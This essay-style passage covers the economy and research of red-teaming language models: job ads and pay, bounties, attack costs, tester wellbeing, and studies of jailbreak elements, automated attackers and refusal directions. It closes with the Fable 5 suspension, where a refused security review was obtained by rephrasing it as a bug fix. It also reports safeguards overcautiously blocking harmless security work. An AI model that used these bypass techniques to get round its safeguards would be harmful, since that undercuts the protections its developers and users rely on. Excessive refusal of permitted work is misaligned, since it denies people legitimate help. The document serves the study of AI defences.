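In April 2023, Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Less than three months later, he announced in his newsletter post *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* that he had graduated and joined Anthropic.

Albert helped to test Anthropic's models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, but soon began working more with its customers. AI Engineer, which lists him as a conference speaker, reports that he now leads Claude Relations, helping developers build products with the models. The two kinds of work use some of the same skills. A feel for the wording that gets a model past a refusal also helps in getting reliable answers from it, and some attackers already called their work prompt engineering. Jailbreak Chat probably wasn't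 his only qualification, since he had a computer science degree and had worked as a software engineer at Google.

Contests now offer a more regular route into paid work. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's new platform has challenges for beginners and training certificates, and that the company invites top performers to work on tests for clients. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He still thought that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, though Gray Swan has a reason to be encouraging because it needs recruits.

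### Three tiers of paid work

AI laboratories employ some attackers as permanent staff. Specialist security firms employ others, who may test models from several laboratories. Data-labelling companies, which supply laboratories with people to write and grade examples, hire contractors by the hour. The table compares one undated job advertisement from each type of employer: OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* and Mercor's *AI Red Team Specialist*.

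| Employer | Advertised pay | What the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (laboratory) | $198,000 to $320,000 a year, plus equity | Depth in cybersecurity or in evaluating models, and a working knowledge of the other; coding; clear explanations |
| Gray Swan (specialist firm) | $110,000 to $185,000 a year, plus a bonus and equity | At least a year of AI red teaming or related research; accessible reports; experience in its contests is a plus |
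| Mercor (hourly contractors) | $50 to $111 an hour | Previous red teaming; a structured approach; clear explanations; a background in psychology, acting or writing is a plus |

All three employers want people who can explain what they found. A client's engineers have to reproduce an attack before they can fix anything, so a tester can't just post a screenshot and leave others to work out what happened, as a hobbyist can. OpenAI also wants its specialist to judge whether a successful attack matters, which takes more than skill at getting past refusals. The specialist has to consider how reliable the attack is and whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

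Trajectory Labs, a start-up that tests models for leading laboratories, puts more weight on the jailbreaks themselves. Its advertisement *AI Red Teamer (Contract)*, which closed on 28 November 2025, offered $50 to $80 an hour and listed successful jailbreaks of frontier models as "highly valued". In *AI Red Teamer*, apparently a later advertisement, the company required such jailbreaks and some ability to program in Python, and valued experience in jailbreaking competitions.

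Both times, applicants had to jailbreak a frontier model in a game before a 30-minute interview with the founders. The game is a sensible test of tacit knowledge, because applicants who can't explain how they choose their next message can still show that they choose well. The employer also doesn't have to rely on a degree or a job title. Mercor, by contrast, has an AI interview applicants about their résumés.

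Over 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, Mercor's hourly range would come to $100,000 to $222,000, which overlaps with the pay for both salaried jobs. But Mercor's pay varies by project, customer and type of content, and a contractor may not find 2,000 hours of work. Gray Swan's staff also get health cover and 28 days of leave. These are advertised ranges from a handful of employers, so they are only a rough guide to what people earn. On another site, Gray Swan gave a top figure of $290,000 for the same job and described a 90-minute interview with live coding.

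### What a successful attack costs

Few clients publish what they spend on testing, but Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) did in *Render Before Reading*. They needed skilled attackers to test a defence against prompt injection. The defence turns emails, web pages and other outside text into pictures before a model reads them. Models can read words in a picture but are less likely to follow instructions written there.

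A specialist company recruited seven experienced red teamers, who spent 144 hours attacking four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model was working as an agent on banking tasks, and the attackers wrote text that it would come across, to try to make it do something its user hadn't asked for. They could see its reply and every action it took, and adjust their next attempt.

The exercise cost about $20,000. The red teamers submitted 2,894 strategies, about 20 an hour, and 386 of them worked. Each attempt cost about $7, and each success about $52. The cost per hour was about $139, more than the top of Mercor's range. The recruiting company's fee may explain some of that difference, but the researchers don't break down the total.

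The $52 is an average over easy and hard targets. A strategy counted as a success if it worked on at least one model, whether the model read it as text or as a picture. The researchers later pooled these attacks with others from two automated methods and tried them all on each model. With ordinary text, at least one attack worked in 98% of the test cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 14% on Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku was easier to attack than usual because the team had told it to act without asking for clarification. When Haiku read pictures instead of text, its figure fell to about 10%.

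A client who wanted new attacks on Opus would therefore probably pay far more than $52 for each. Many of the 386 successes may also be variations on one idea, and a developer who wants to fix a model cares more about the number of distinct ideas than the number of successes.

### Bounties and who bears the risk

A company that runs a bug bounty pays only for results, so attackers who fail go unpaid, whereas experts hired by the hour are paid either way. In 2024, Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack safeguards it hadn't yet released, for up to $15,000. When it tested the predecessors of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours competing for rewards of up to $15,000. One full reward, divided across all those hours, would have come to about $5 an hour.

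HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge with 339 participants, in which four teams shared $55,000. The other participants gained practice and perhaps some reputation. Such odds may suit hobbyists who would attack models in their spare time anyway, but they make bounties a poor substitute for a salary.

The main public programmes don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers other ways of abusing its products, such as text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak private data. The company excludes jailbreaks and says it won't reward, for example, getting a model to produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Anthropic limits its public bounty to faults in its infrastructure and code, but its May 2026 policy gives a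 separate email address for reporting jailbreaks.

OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time to qualify for a bounty. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that work one time in five, which could still be very useful to a criminal who can send them to thousands of people.

The large rewards for jailbreaks are in private programmes, which concentrate on universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the company's top reward to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could defeat its unreleased classifiers on questions about weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April, offered the same amount for a single prompt that, in a new chat, got answers to five questions about biological risks without setting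 off the company's moderation. OpenAI invited testers it had already vetted and considered applications from others.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. At the hourly cost in Zhang and colleagues' study, $50,000 would pay for about 360 hours of expert work. Testers spent far more than 360 hours on Cunningham and colleagues' strongest system without finding a universal jailbreak, so a bounty may be much cheaper for a company than paying experts by the hour to search for something so rare.

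Flaws in ordinary software can earn more than jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now offers up to $100,000, before bonuses, for an exceptional critical vulnerability. One likely reason is that engineers can usually fix such a flaw for good, which is harder with a jailbreak. OpenAI will consider safety problems outside its listed categories only if they come with specific steps for fixing them. But critical vulnerabilities in its main products that are not exceptional earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, less than a universal jailbreak in biology.

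### What paid testing leaves out

Hourly contracts and bounties both make it easiest to pay for things a client can count. The collections of test prompts that red teaming produces have a similar effect, because they determine which harms later tests can detect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who design and evaluate such collections. Some treated the work as open exploration and others as classification, depending on their professional background. The study found that their ideas about risk led them to overlook who was using a model, in what setting and through what kind of interaction.

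A table of drug doses may be routine for a nurse using a hospital's system but dangerous for a distressed teenager using a chatbot at home. Testers can't tell these cases apart with a prompt that only asks for the table. They also can't use a single prompt to find harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

Singh and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. Their broader objection is that participants in such events could evaluate systems companies had already built but had no part in shaping those still in development. One interviewee, Will, thought that much of what companies called red teaming was routine checking they should have done before release. Another, Ryan, would ask who had made a model, what safeguards surrounded it and what the company planned to connect it to, none of which a tester can find out with only a chat window.

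Some failures happen without an attacker. Singh and colleagues describe a contest in which people looked for innocent requests that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Some prompts containing words such as "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. A tester who is paid only for breaking through safeguards has little reason to look for such failures.

Narrow tests still have an advantage, because two testers will agree on whether an agent sent money to the wrong account but may disagree about whether an answer is demeaning. A client can also repeat a narrow test on its next model and compare the results. Some employers have widened the work since Will and Ryan spoke in 2023. Mercor's contractors, for example, may move from jailbreaks to projects on harassment and disinformation. But a contractor who joins for one project is poorly placed to investigate how the client makes decisions,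 which is the part of traditional red teaming that Singh and colleagues most want to recover.

### The strain on testers

Some of the work is unpleasant. A tester may spend the day trying to get a model to produce threats, abuse or encouragement to self-harm, and has to read the results closely enough to judge them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how this affects people, so it draws on studies of content moderators and others who regularly face disturbing material, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

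The comparison with moderators is useful but incomplete, because moderators review what other people have made, while red teamers also have to imagine the harm and try to bring it about. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* calls this an "antagonistic imagination". *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes much of the strain particular to red teaming to repeatedly playing malicious people, anticipating what they might do and documenting it. Attackers who rely on psychology, as Valen Tagliabue does, may have to keep up a role like this for a whole conversation. They know the target is a machine, but they still have to work out what would pressure or manipulate a person.

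This is a plausible account of how the work could cause harm, but it doesn't establish how often it does. The risk surely depends on the subject, and is greater for people whose assignments involve violence or sexual abuse. Zhang and colleagues' red teamers were trying to misdirect a banking agent, which is unlikely to distress anyone, and many hobbyists find attacking models fun.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that organisations and their sponsors should provide more mental health support as a matter of workplace safety. It points to military psychiatry after the Second World War, when doctors in Britain and the United States began trying to prevent psychological harm in soldiers as well as treat it. For red teamers, prevention might mean limiting the hours spent on the worst material and letting people refuse a subject. None of the job advertisements above mentions such measures. Contractors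 probably have the least protection, since they may work alone at home and lose income if they turn down a project. Those who have signed a confidentiality agreement may also not feel free to talk to other attackers about a bad day.

### When the best attackers can't share

Hobbyists built up their knowledge by posting attacks and copying one another, but many of the people who now do the most advanced work aren't allowed to do this. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 programme put every prompt, reply, finding and communication under a non-disclosure agreement. Gray Swan runs private contests for laboratories, sometimes on models without safeguards, and Kahn reports that participants must also sign non-disclosure agreements. BT6, the group that includes Pliny, has refused work because of such agreements.

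Secrecy is easiest to defend for biological weapons, where a published universal jailbreak could do the most harm. Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The score for obtaining it is highest if the jailbreak is public and zero if a trusted person has reported it and kept it confidential.

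That is a reasonable way to measure the immediate danger, but someone else may have the same idea, as rival teams in the SaTML contest often did. A low score could therefore falsely reassure a developer who assumes that nobody else will discover a secret jailbreak.

Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed, since attacks that beat a well-defended model often work on weaker ones too. A tester whose confidentiality agreement covers all findings may be unable to warn other developers about a jailbreak. Under Anthropic's public bounty for software faults, researchers must wait for written confirmation before they publish, but the company promises never to stop them from reporting similar faults elsewhere. Private jailbreak programmes could make the same promise without publishing any attacks.

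The main loss for beginners is probably new examples, since they can't adapt a jailbreak that only a laboratory has seen. Testers bound by confidentiality agreements may have to keep a prompt secret, but they take their sense of which approaches work to their next job and can pass some of it on to colleagues. Trajectory Labs, for instance, offers recruits mentoring from experienced researchers. More of this knowledge now spreads within workplaces that newcomers first have to get into.

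Paid work doesn't have to be secret. Zhang and colleagues paid their experts and still plan to release the data. For ethical reasons, they kept only the attacks and recorded nothing about how the red teamers thought or behaved, so readers will be able to study the successful texts but not why an attacker abandoned one idea for another. Inie and colleagues could ask about that because their interviewees were free to attack a model in front of them, whereas many of today's best testers would need a client's permission first.

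## What the attackers' knowledge shows about the models

Experienced attackers often can't explain why they expect one approach to work and another to fail. Researchers can still test those expectations by having an expert choose a set of attacks in advance and comparing its success rate with that of a random set. If the expert's set does better, the expert knows something about the models, and the choices may help show what that is.

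### An expert's choices against random ones

The research organisation FAR.AI made this comparison in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks down into 67 reusable elements, most adapted from research papers, public code and forums. Twenty-three elements carry the forbidden request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. The other 44 support the request. They consist of 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways of changing the form of the text, and six follow-up messages fixed in advance. The elements combine in more than 100 million ways.

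The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. Every request was for help with an attack in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in any one subject. To save money, the team tried each combination on a few requests first and dropped it if it did badly.

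| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For the two strongest models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives only a minimum cost, because after 1,000 failed attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

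On the two weak models, the expert's combinations were more likely than the random ones to be universal jailbreaks (about 12 times as likely on Grok and 26 times on Gemini) and to work in several subjects. The expert hadn't tailored them to any model or subject, so a red teamer who focused only on Grok might have done better.

Much of the expert's advantage came from knowing which elements to leave out. Timm and colleagues measured how much each element helped by comparing the success rates of random combinations with and without it. The five elements that the expert favoured most, relative to random choice, all raised the success rate. Another five, which the expert never used, made almost no difference or lowered it. Yu and colleagues had similarly found that self-rated experts mostly skipped the approaches that were bound to fail.

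This is good evidence that the expert's experience reflected something real about the models. It also suggests that a beginner without that experience could draw up a similar shortlist by running the random search and looking at which elements helped. The beginner would still have to work out which elements go well together, and the team didn't test whether a shortlist built this way would match the expert's results.

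The researchers also asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses. For each of the ten pairings of a weak model with a subject, they compared the average success rates of the expert's combinations and the random ones. The pairings ranked in almost the same order on both measures (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order), and the expert's combinations did very well where random ones did fairly well. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively and didn't uncover new kinds of weakness.

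However, the study's design made that result likely. The expert had to build every attack from the same 67 elements, use each of the 23 ways of carrying a request about equally often, and finish before seeing any replies. Someone free to invent a new element might have found a weakness that no combination of the existing elements could reach. The study also used only one expert, so its results can't show how much experts differ.

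### People and automated attackers

A list of attacks written in advance leaves out much of what practised attackers do. Ruth, the player in the password game, chose each message after reading the previous reply. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search for an attack in this way, because running them for every combination and request would have cost too much.

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares people and software at this kind of attack. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences, most of which had let almost nothing through in their designers' own tests, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In 29 scenarios, contestants in the researchers' competition and an automated search both tried to plant text that would make an agent do something its user hadn't asked for. The search used a language model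 to keep rewriting earlier attempts based on how well they had worked, with a limit of 800 tries.

At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because there were often hundreds of them and the search ran only once per scenario. The researchers think several independent runs would have helped it a lot. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. In October 2025, a single run of the search was already competitive with a dedicated individual.

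The researchers didn't notice any completely new strategy in what the search produced. It had tried codes, poems, other languages, fake system messages and many other methods that people had already written about. Most human attackers also adapt what others have published.

Software has improved since then, and by November 2026 Google DeepMind's automated attackers were beating models that had held up well in contests. The newer systems can also retain and reuse what they learn. One example is GPT-Red, an attack model that learns new strategies through repeated practice, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

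Much of the craft may be tacit even though a machine can acquire it, because an attack model that learns by practice doesn't end up with a set of rules that anyone can read. Its skill is spread across a huge number of learned values, so an engineer who wants to know why it chose a particular wording faces much the same difficulty as Inie and colleagues did with their interviewees. Practice seems to produce skill that is hard to put into words in both people and models. But a company can copy the model, whereas a human red teamer has to train a successor slowly and may not fully succeed.

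Attackers can easily write down a shortlist of effective elements, as the leaderboard shows, but it is harder to write down how to respond to an unexpected refusal. That skill seems to matter more as models improve. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on those two models, with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising the text had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded kept adjusting to the model's replies.

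*The Attacker Moves Second* found a similar gap. A standard attack with fixed wording never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no extra defences, but the automated search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

### Whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness

Attacks that look very different, such as a persona, a coded message and a string of gibberish, may have a similar effect inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful questions on four small open models that are now old.

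For each type that worked well, they gave the model the same questions with and without the jailbreak. They recorded the numbers in one of the model's middle layers at the end of the prompt, subtracted the plain version from the jailbroken one, and averaged the differences:

*jailbreak vector = average of (numbers with the jailbreak − numbers without it)*

The result is a vector, a list of numbers that describes how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's internal state. If two types work in unrelated ways, undoing the shift from one shouldn't do much to stop the other. To test this, the team reran jailbreaks that had succeeded, subtracting a vector from the model's internal numbers as it processed the text. They tried each vector on jailbreaks of its own type and of the other types.

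Without any subtraction, all these jailbreaks worked. Subtracting a vector cut the average success rate to below 5% for most vectors and to 14% for the least effective one. Even a vector derived from computer-generated gibberish that no person could interpret stopped every jailbreak on the three models where the researchers tried it. Subtracting random vectors of the same size, as a control, left between 57% and 71% of the jailbreaks working, so disturbing the model explains part of the effect, but far from all of it.

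The vectors also worked across jailbreaks with the two causes Wei and colleagues had proposed, competing objectives and gaps in what safety training covers. Ball and colleagues took this as a sign that different jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism.

Ball and colleagues also looked at what that mechanism might be. One possibility was that jailbreaks stop a model from recognising a request as harmful. In most of the models, the effective jailbreaks did weaken the internal signal of harm, but the ones that weakened it most weren't reliably the most successful. Another possibility comes from work they cite by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's internal numbers largely controls whether it refuses, and that removing this direction is enough to jailbreak the model.

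If refusal depends on something so simple, the vectors may all have worked by pushing the model back towards refusing. That would explain why one vector could stop so many types of jailbreak. But it would mean only that the jailbreaks share a last step, since the same push could counter jailbreaks that prevent refusal in different ways.

Newer studies also point to a late step. In the role-play jailbreaks that Chowdhury and colleagues examined, the signal of harm had mostly faded by the time the answer began. Other attacks, such as fake reasoning and long conversations, seem to start differently. They could all lead to the same failure to refuse, but finding out would require testing the whole range of attacks on one recent model, which none of these studies did.

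Developers can use a model's internal signals without knowing whether jailbreaks share a common cause. In July 2026, OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol. They monitor the model's internal numbers while it writes, and if the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then decides whether to block the rest or let it continue. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ. Like Anthropic's linear probe, they check for harmful content rather than signs of a jailbreak, so they could work well even if every jailbreak had a different cause.

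### How long it takes to break a model

Extra work on safeguards has made a large difference, which would be unlikely if all jailbreaks shared a weakness that developers can't remove. The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers attack models before and after release and record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Getting past one model's safeguards on biological misuse took ten minutes of an expert's time, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

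Those two numbers measure slightly different things, because the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the testers had to invent a new jailbreak for the later model. Whoever discovered the public weakness may have spent days on it, which the ten minutes don't include. If the new jailbreak leaked before the developer fixed the problem, the next attacker might also need only minutes. Xander Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about his team's work at the institute.

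It is still useful for comparing targets. Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The latest models from two different developers took about 30 minutes and five hours. These differences help explain why reports about jailbreaking conflict so much. A developer can truthfully describe months of strong test results on biological weapons even if a hobbyist posted an obscene reply from the same model on the day it came out.

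The institute attributes the progress mainly to companies' work on their safeguards, and much less to models getting smarter. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a contest it ran with Gray Swan. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Anthropic reported similar results in 2025. In about 600 prompt injection scenarios, as Willison noted at the time, Claude Opus 4 prevented 71% of attacks without added safeguards, slightly fewer than the 74% prevented by Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and less capable model. Safeguards raised the figures to 89% for Opus 4 and 88% for Sonnet 3.7, so they made much more difference than a newer generation of model did. Even so, Willison thought letting through one attack in ten was "still really bad".

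Effort also seems to explain why some subjects are better protected than others. When Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3, their expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology. None of the same combinations was universal for biology against its successor, Grok 4.5, but the expert had at least about as many successes as before in each of the other four subjects. A general improvement would probably have helped in every subject, so the company seems to have worked on biology in particular.

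Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest case of a defence that improved through repeated attack. The company writes a list of what is and isn't allowed in a dangerous subject and has a model generate training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the team can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. Testers found universal jailbreaks for the early versions, but none for the final design that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026.

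Timm and colleagues attribute the top results on their leaderboard to this kind of persistence. Anthropic had put classifiers on a released model in May 2025 and OpenAI had introduced a layered system that July, so both had been improving their safeguards for about a year when FAR.AI tested them. The tests also found no universal jailbreak for the companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. However, in February 2026 the AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

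### A model that passed one test and failed another

How secure GPT-5.6 Sol appeared depended heavily on who attacked it. In FAR.AI's test, none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for the model. Before its release, the AI Security Institute had attacked its safeguards against cyber misuse in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in each, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program and developing a way to exploit it.

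The institute had advantages a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI let the institute's testers read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of the policy, and showed them immediately how the classifiers had judged each message. Feedback like this should make the search for a working attack much faster, for the same reason that Ruth made progress once she could tell which filter had stopped her. The testers could also adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's combinations were fixed. Before FAR.AI tested the released model, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported.

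So the two results are consistent. FAR.AI's result shows that an attacker who relies on familiar techniques is unlikely to succeed, which matters because most attackers rely on them. Timm and colleagues present their standard as a minimum and say that passing it doesn't make a model secure. The institute's result shows that well-informed experts could still get past the safeguards, and the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

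OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. It tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so it lost almost no ability. Earlier jailbreaks had often weakened models more, as when coded requests reduced the accuracy of the model in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's result suggests that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

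The safeguards did far better against this jailbreak than the model's own ability would suggest. With them on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI made further changes. This shows that OpenAI could repair a known weakness, but it is little evidence of how the safeguards would do against the next jailbreak, which may be different enough to get past the repair.

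The model's own training has also improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's next model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are OpenAI's own and include attacks it already knew about, but this is still a big change for a model that came only a couple of months later.

Attackers improve too, which makes these figures hard to compare across years. Davies said that each time defenders had made progress in the previous two years, his team had responded with more sophisticated attacks. An attacker who stopped learning in 2023 would find today's best models almost impossible to break. The attacker who needs seven hours for a jailbreak is more skilful than the one who needed ten minutes the year before, so the defences may have improved more than the times suggest.

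Stronger safeguards also make some legitimate work harder. OpenAI said the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, but conceded that they could interfere with harmless work. It expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some defensive security work at first. The problem is a little easier in biology, because comparatively few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas programmers look for security flaws all the time.

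### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models was taken offline because of this problem. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by turning both models off for everyone. Willison, whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, got his last reply at about 9:58 p.m.

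The government's position is known mainly from other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the concern as a possible way around safeguards that limited the model's use for certain security tasks, such as identifying software flaws. It also said a US official had confirmed the directive.

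Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration of the method, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. It said the method had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic called the method "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and pointed out that people who defend computer systems use the same ability every day.

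Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, for her opinion and showed her the White House's report on the jailbreak. She said the company wasn't paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes at length, the testers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but fixed it when they asked it to. The testers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

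Moussouris didn't think this was a jailbreak. Defenders have to be able to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she thought the model had done exactly what it should. She also doubted that Anthropic could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A model that can write secure code has to know what insecure code looks like, and Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *GPT-5.6* that defending software takes much of the same work as attacking it.

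There is also a reasonable case that this was a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused a request, and the testers got much the same information by asking for it differently, which is how many jailbreaks work. If Anthropic's rules forbade the model to point out security flaws, the second request got around those rules, however harmless it sounded. The model also can't tell from the code who owns it, so a criminal could ask it to repair someone else's program and then use the repair to find the weakness in copies that nobody had updated.

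The testers found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards only if the model was right to refuse to review the code at first. Otherwise, they had just found a way to get legitimate help from an overcautious model. OpenAI's published policy for GPT-5.6 allows debugging and lets people use the model to look for flaws in code themselves. It forbids high-risk work such as long automated hunts for flaws and chains of attacks on other people's live systems. Under those rules, the testers' request would probably have been ordinary use, so the same conversation could count as a jailbreak on one company's model but not on another's.

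The two sides also differed about how much a narrow jailbreak matters. OpenAI, which wasn't a party to the dispute, gives a reason to worry mainly about universal jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each will soon find the work too slow and expensive. That argument applies less well here, because a request to fix code can be reused on any code, even though it may get only a narrow kind of help. Its danger would depend on how much work the attacker still had to do afterwards, and the manual steps in Moussouris's account suggest this was a fair amount.

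Some of the dispute was about more than the technique. Willison quoted an Axios report in which a person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the models' return might depend on officials no longer feeling dismissed. Axios also raised the possibility that Anthropic could make its models impossible to jailbreak, but noted that this might not be achievable. Judging by the AI Security Institute's tests, no company had done so by then, so a government that suspended every model with a known jailbreak would have to suspend all of them.

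The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Customers began to regain access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

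In September, OpenAI said that it was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale suggests how such a system might rate the method used in the Fable 5 case. The method would score low for what it adds to an attacker's abilities, if other models could do the same work without it, and high for how easily an attacker could obtain it, because newspapers had described it. A shared scale would at least have given Anthropic and the government specific ratings to discuss, but they would still have had to decide whether a model that is allowed to repair a security flaw should also be allowed to reveal where the flaw is.
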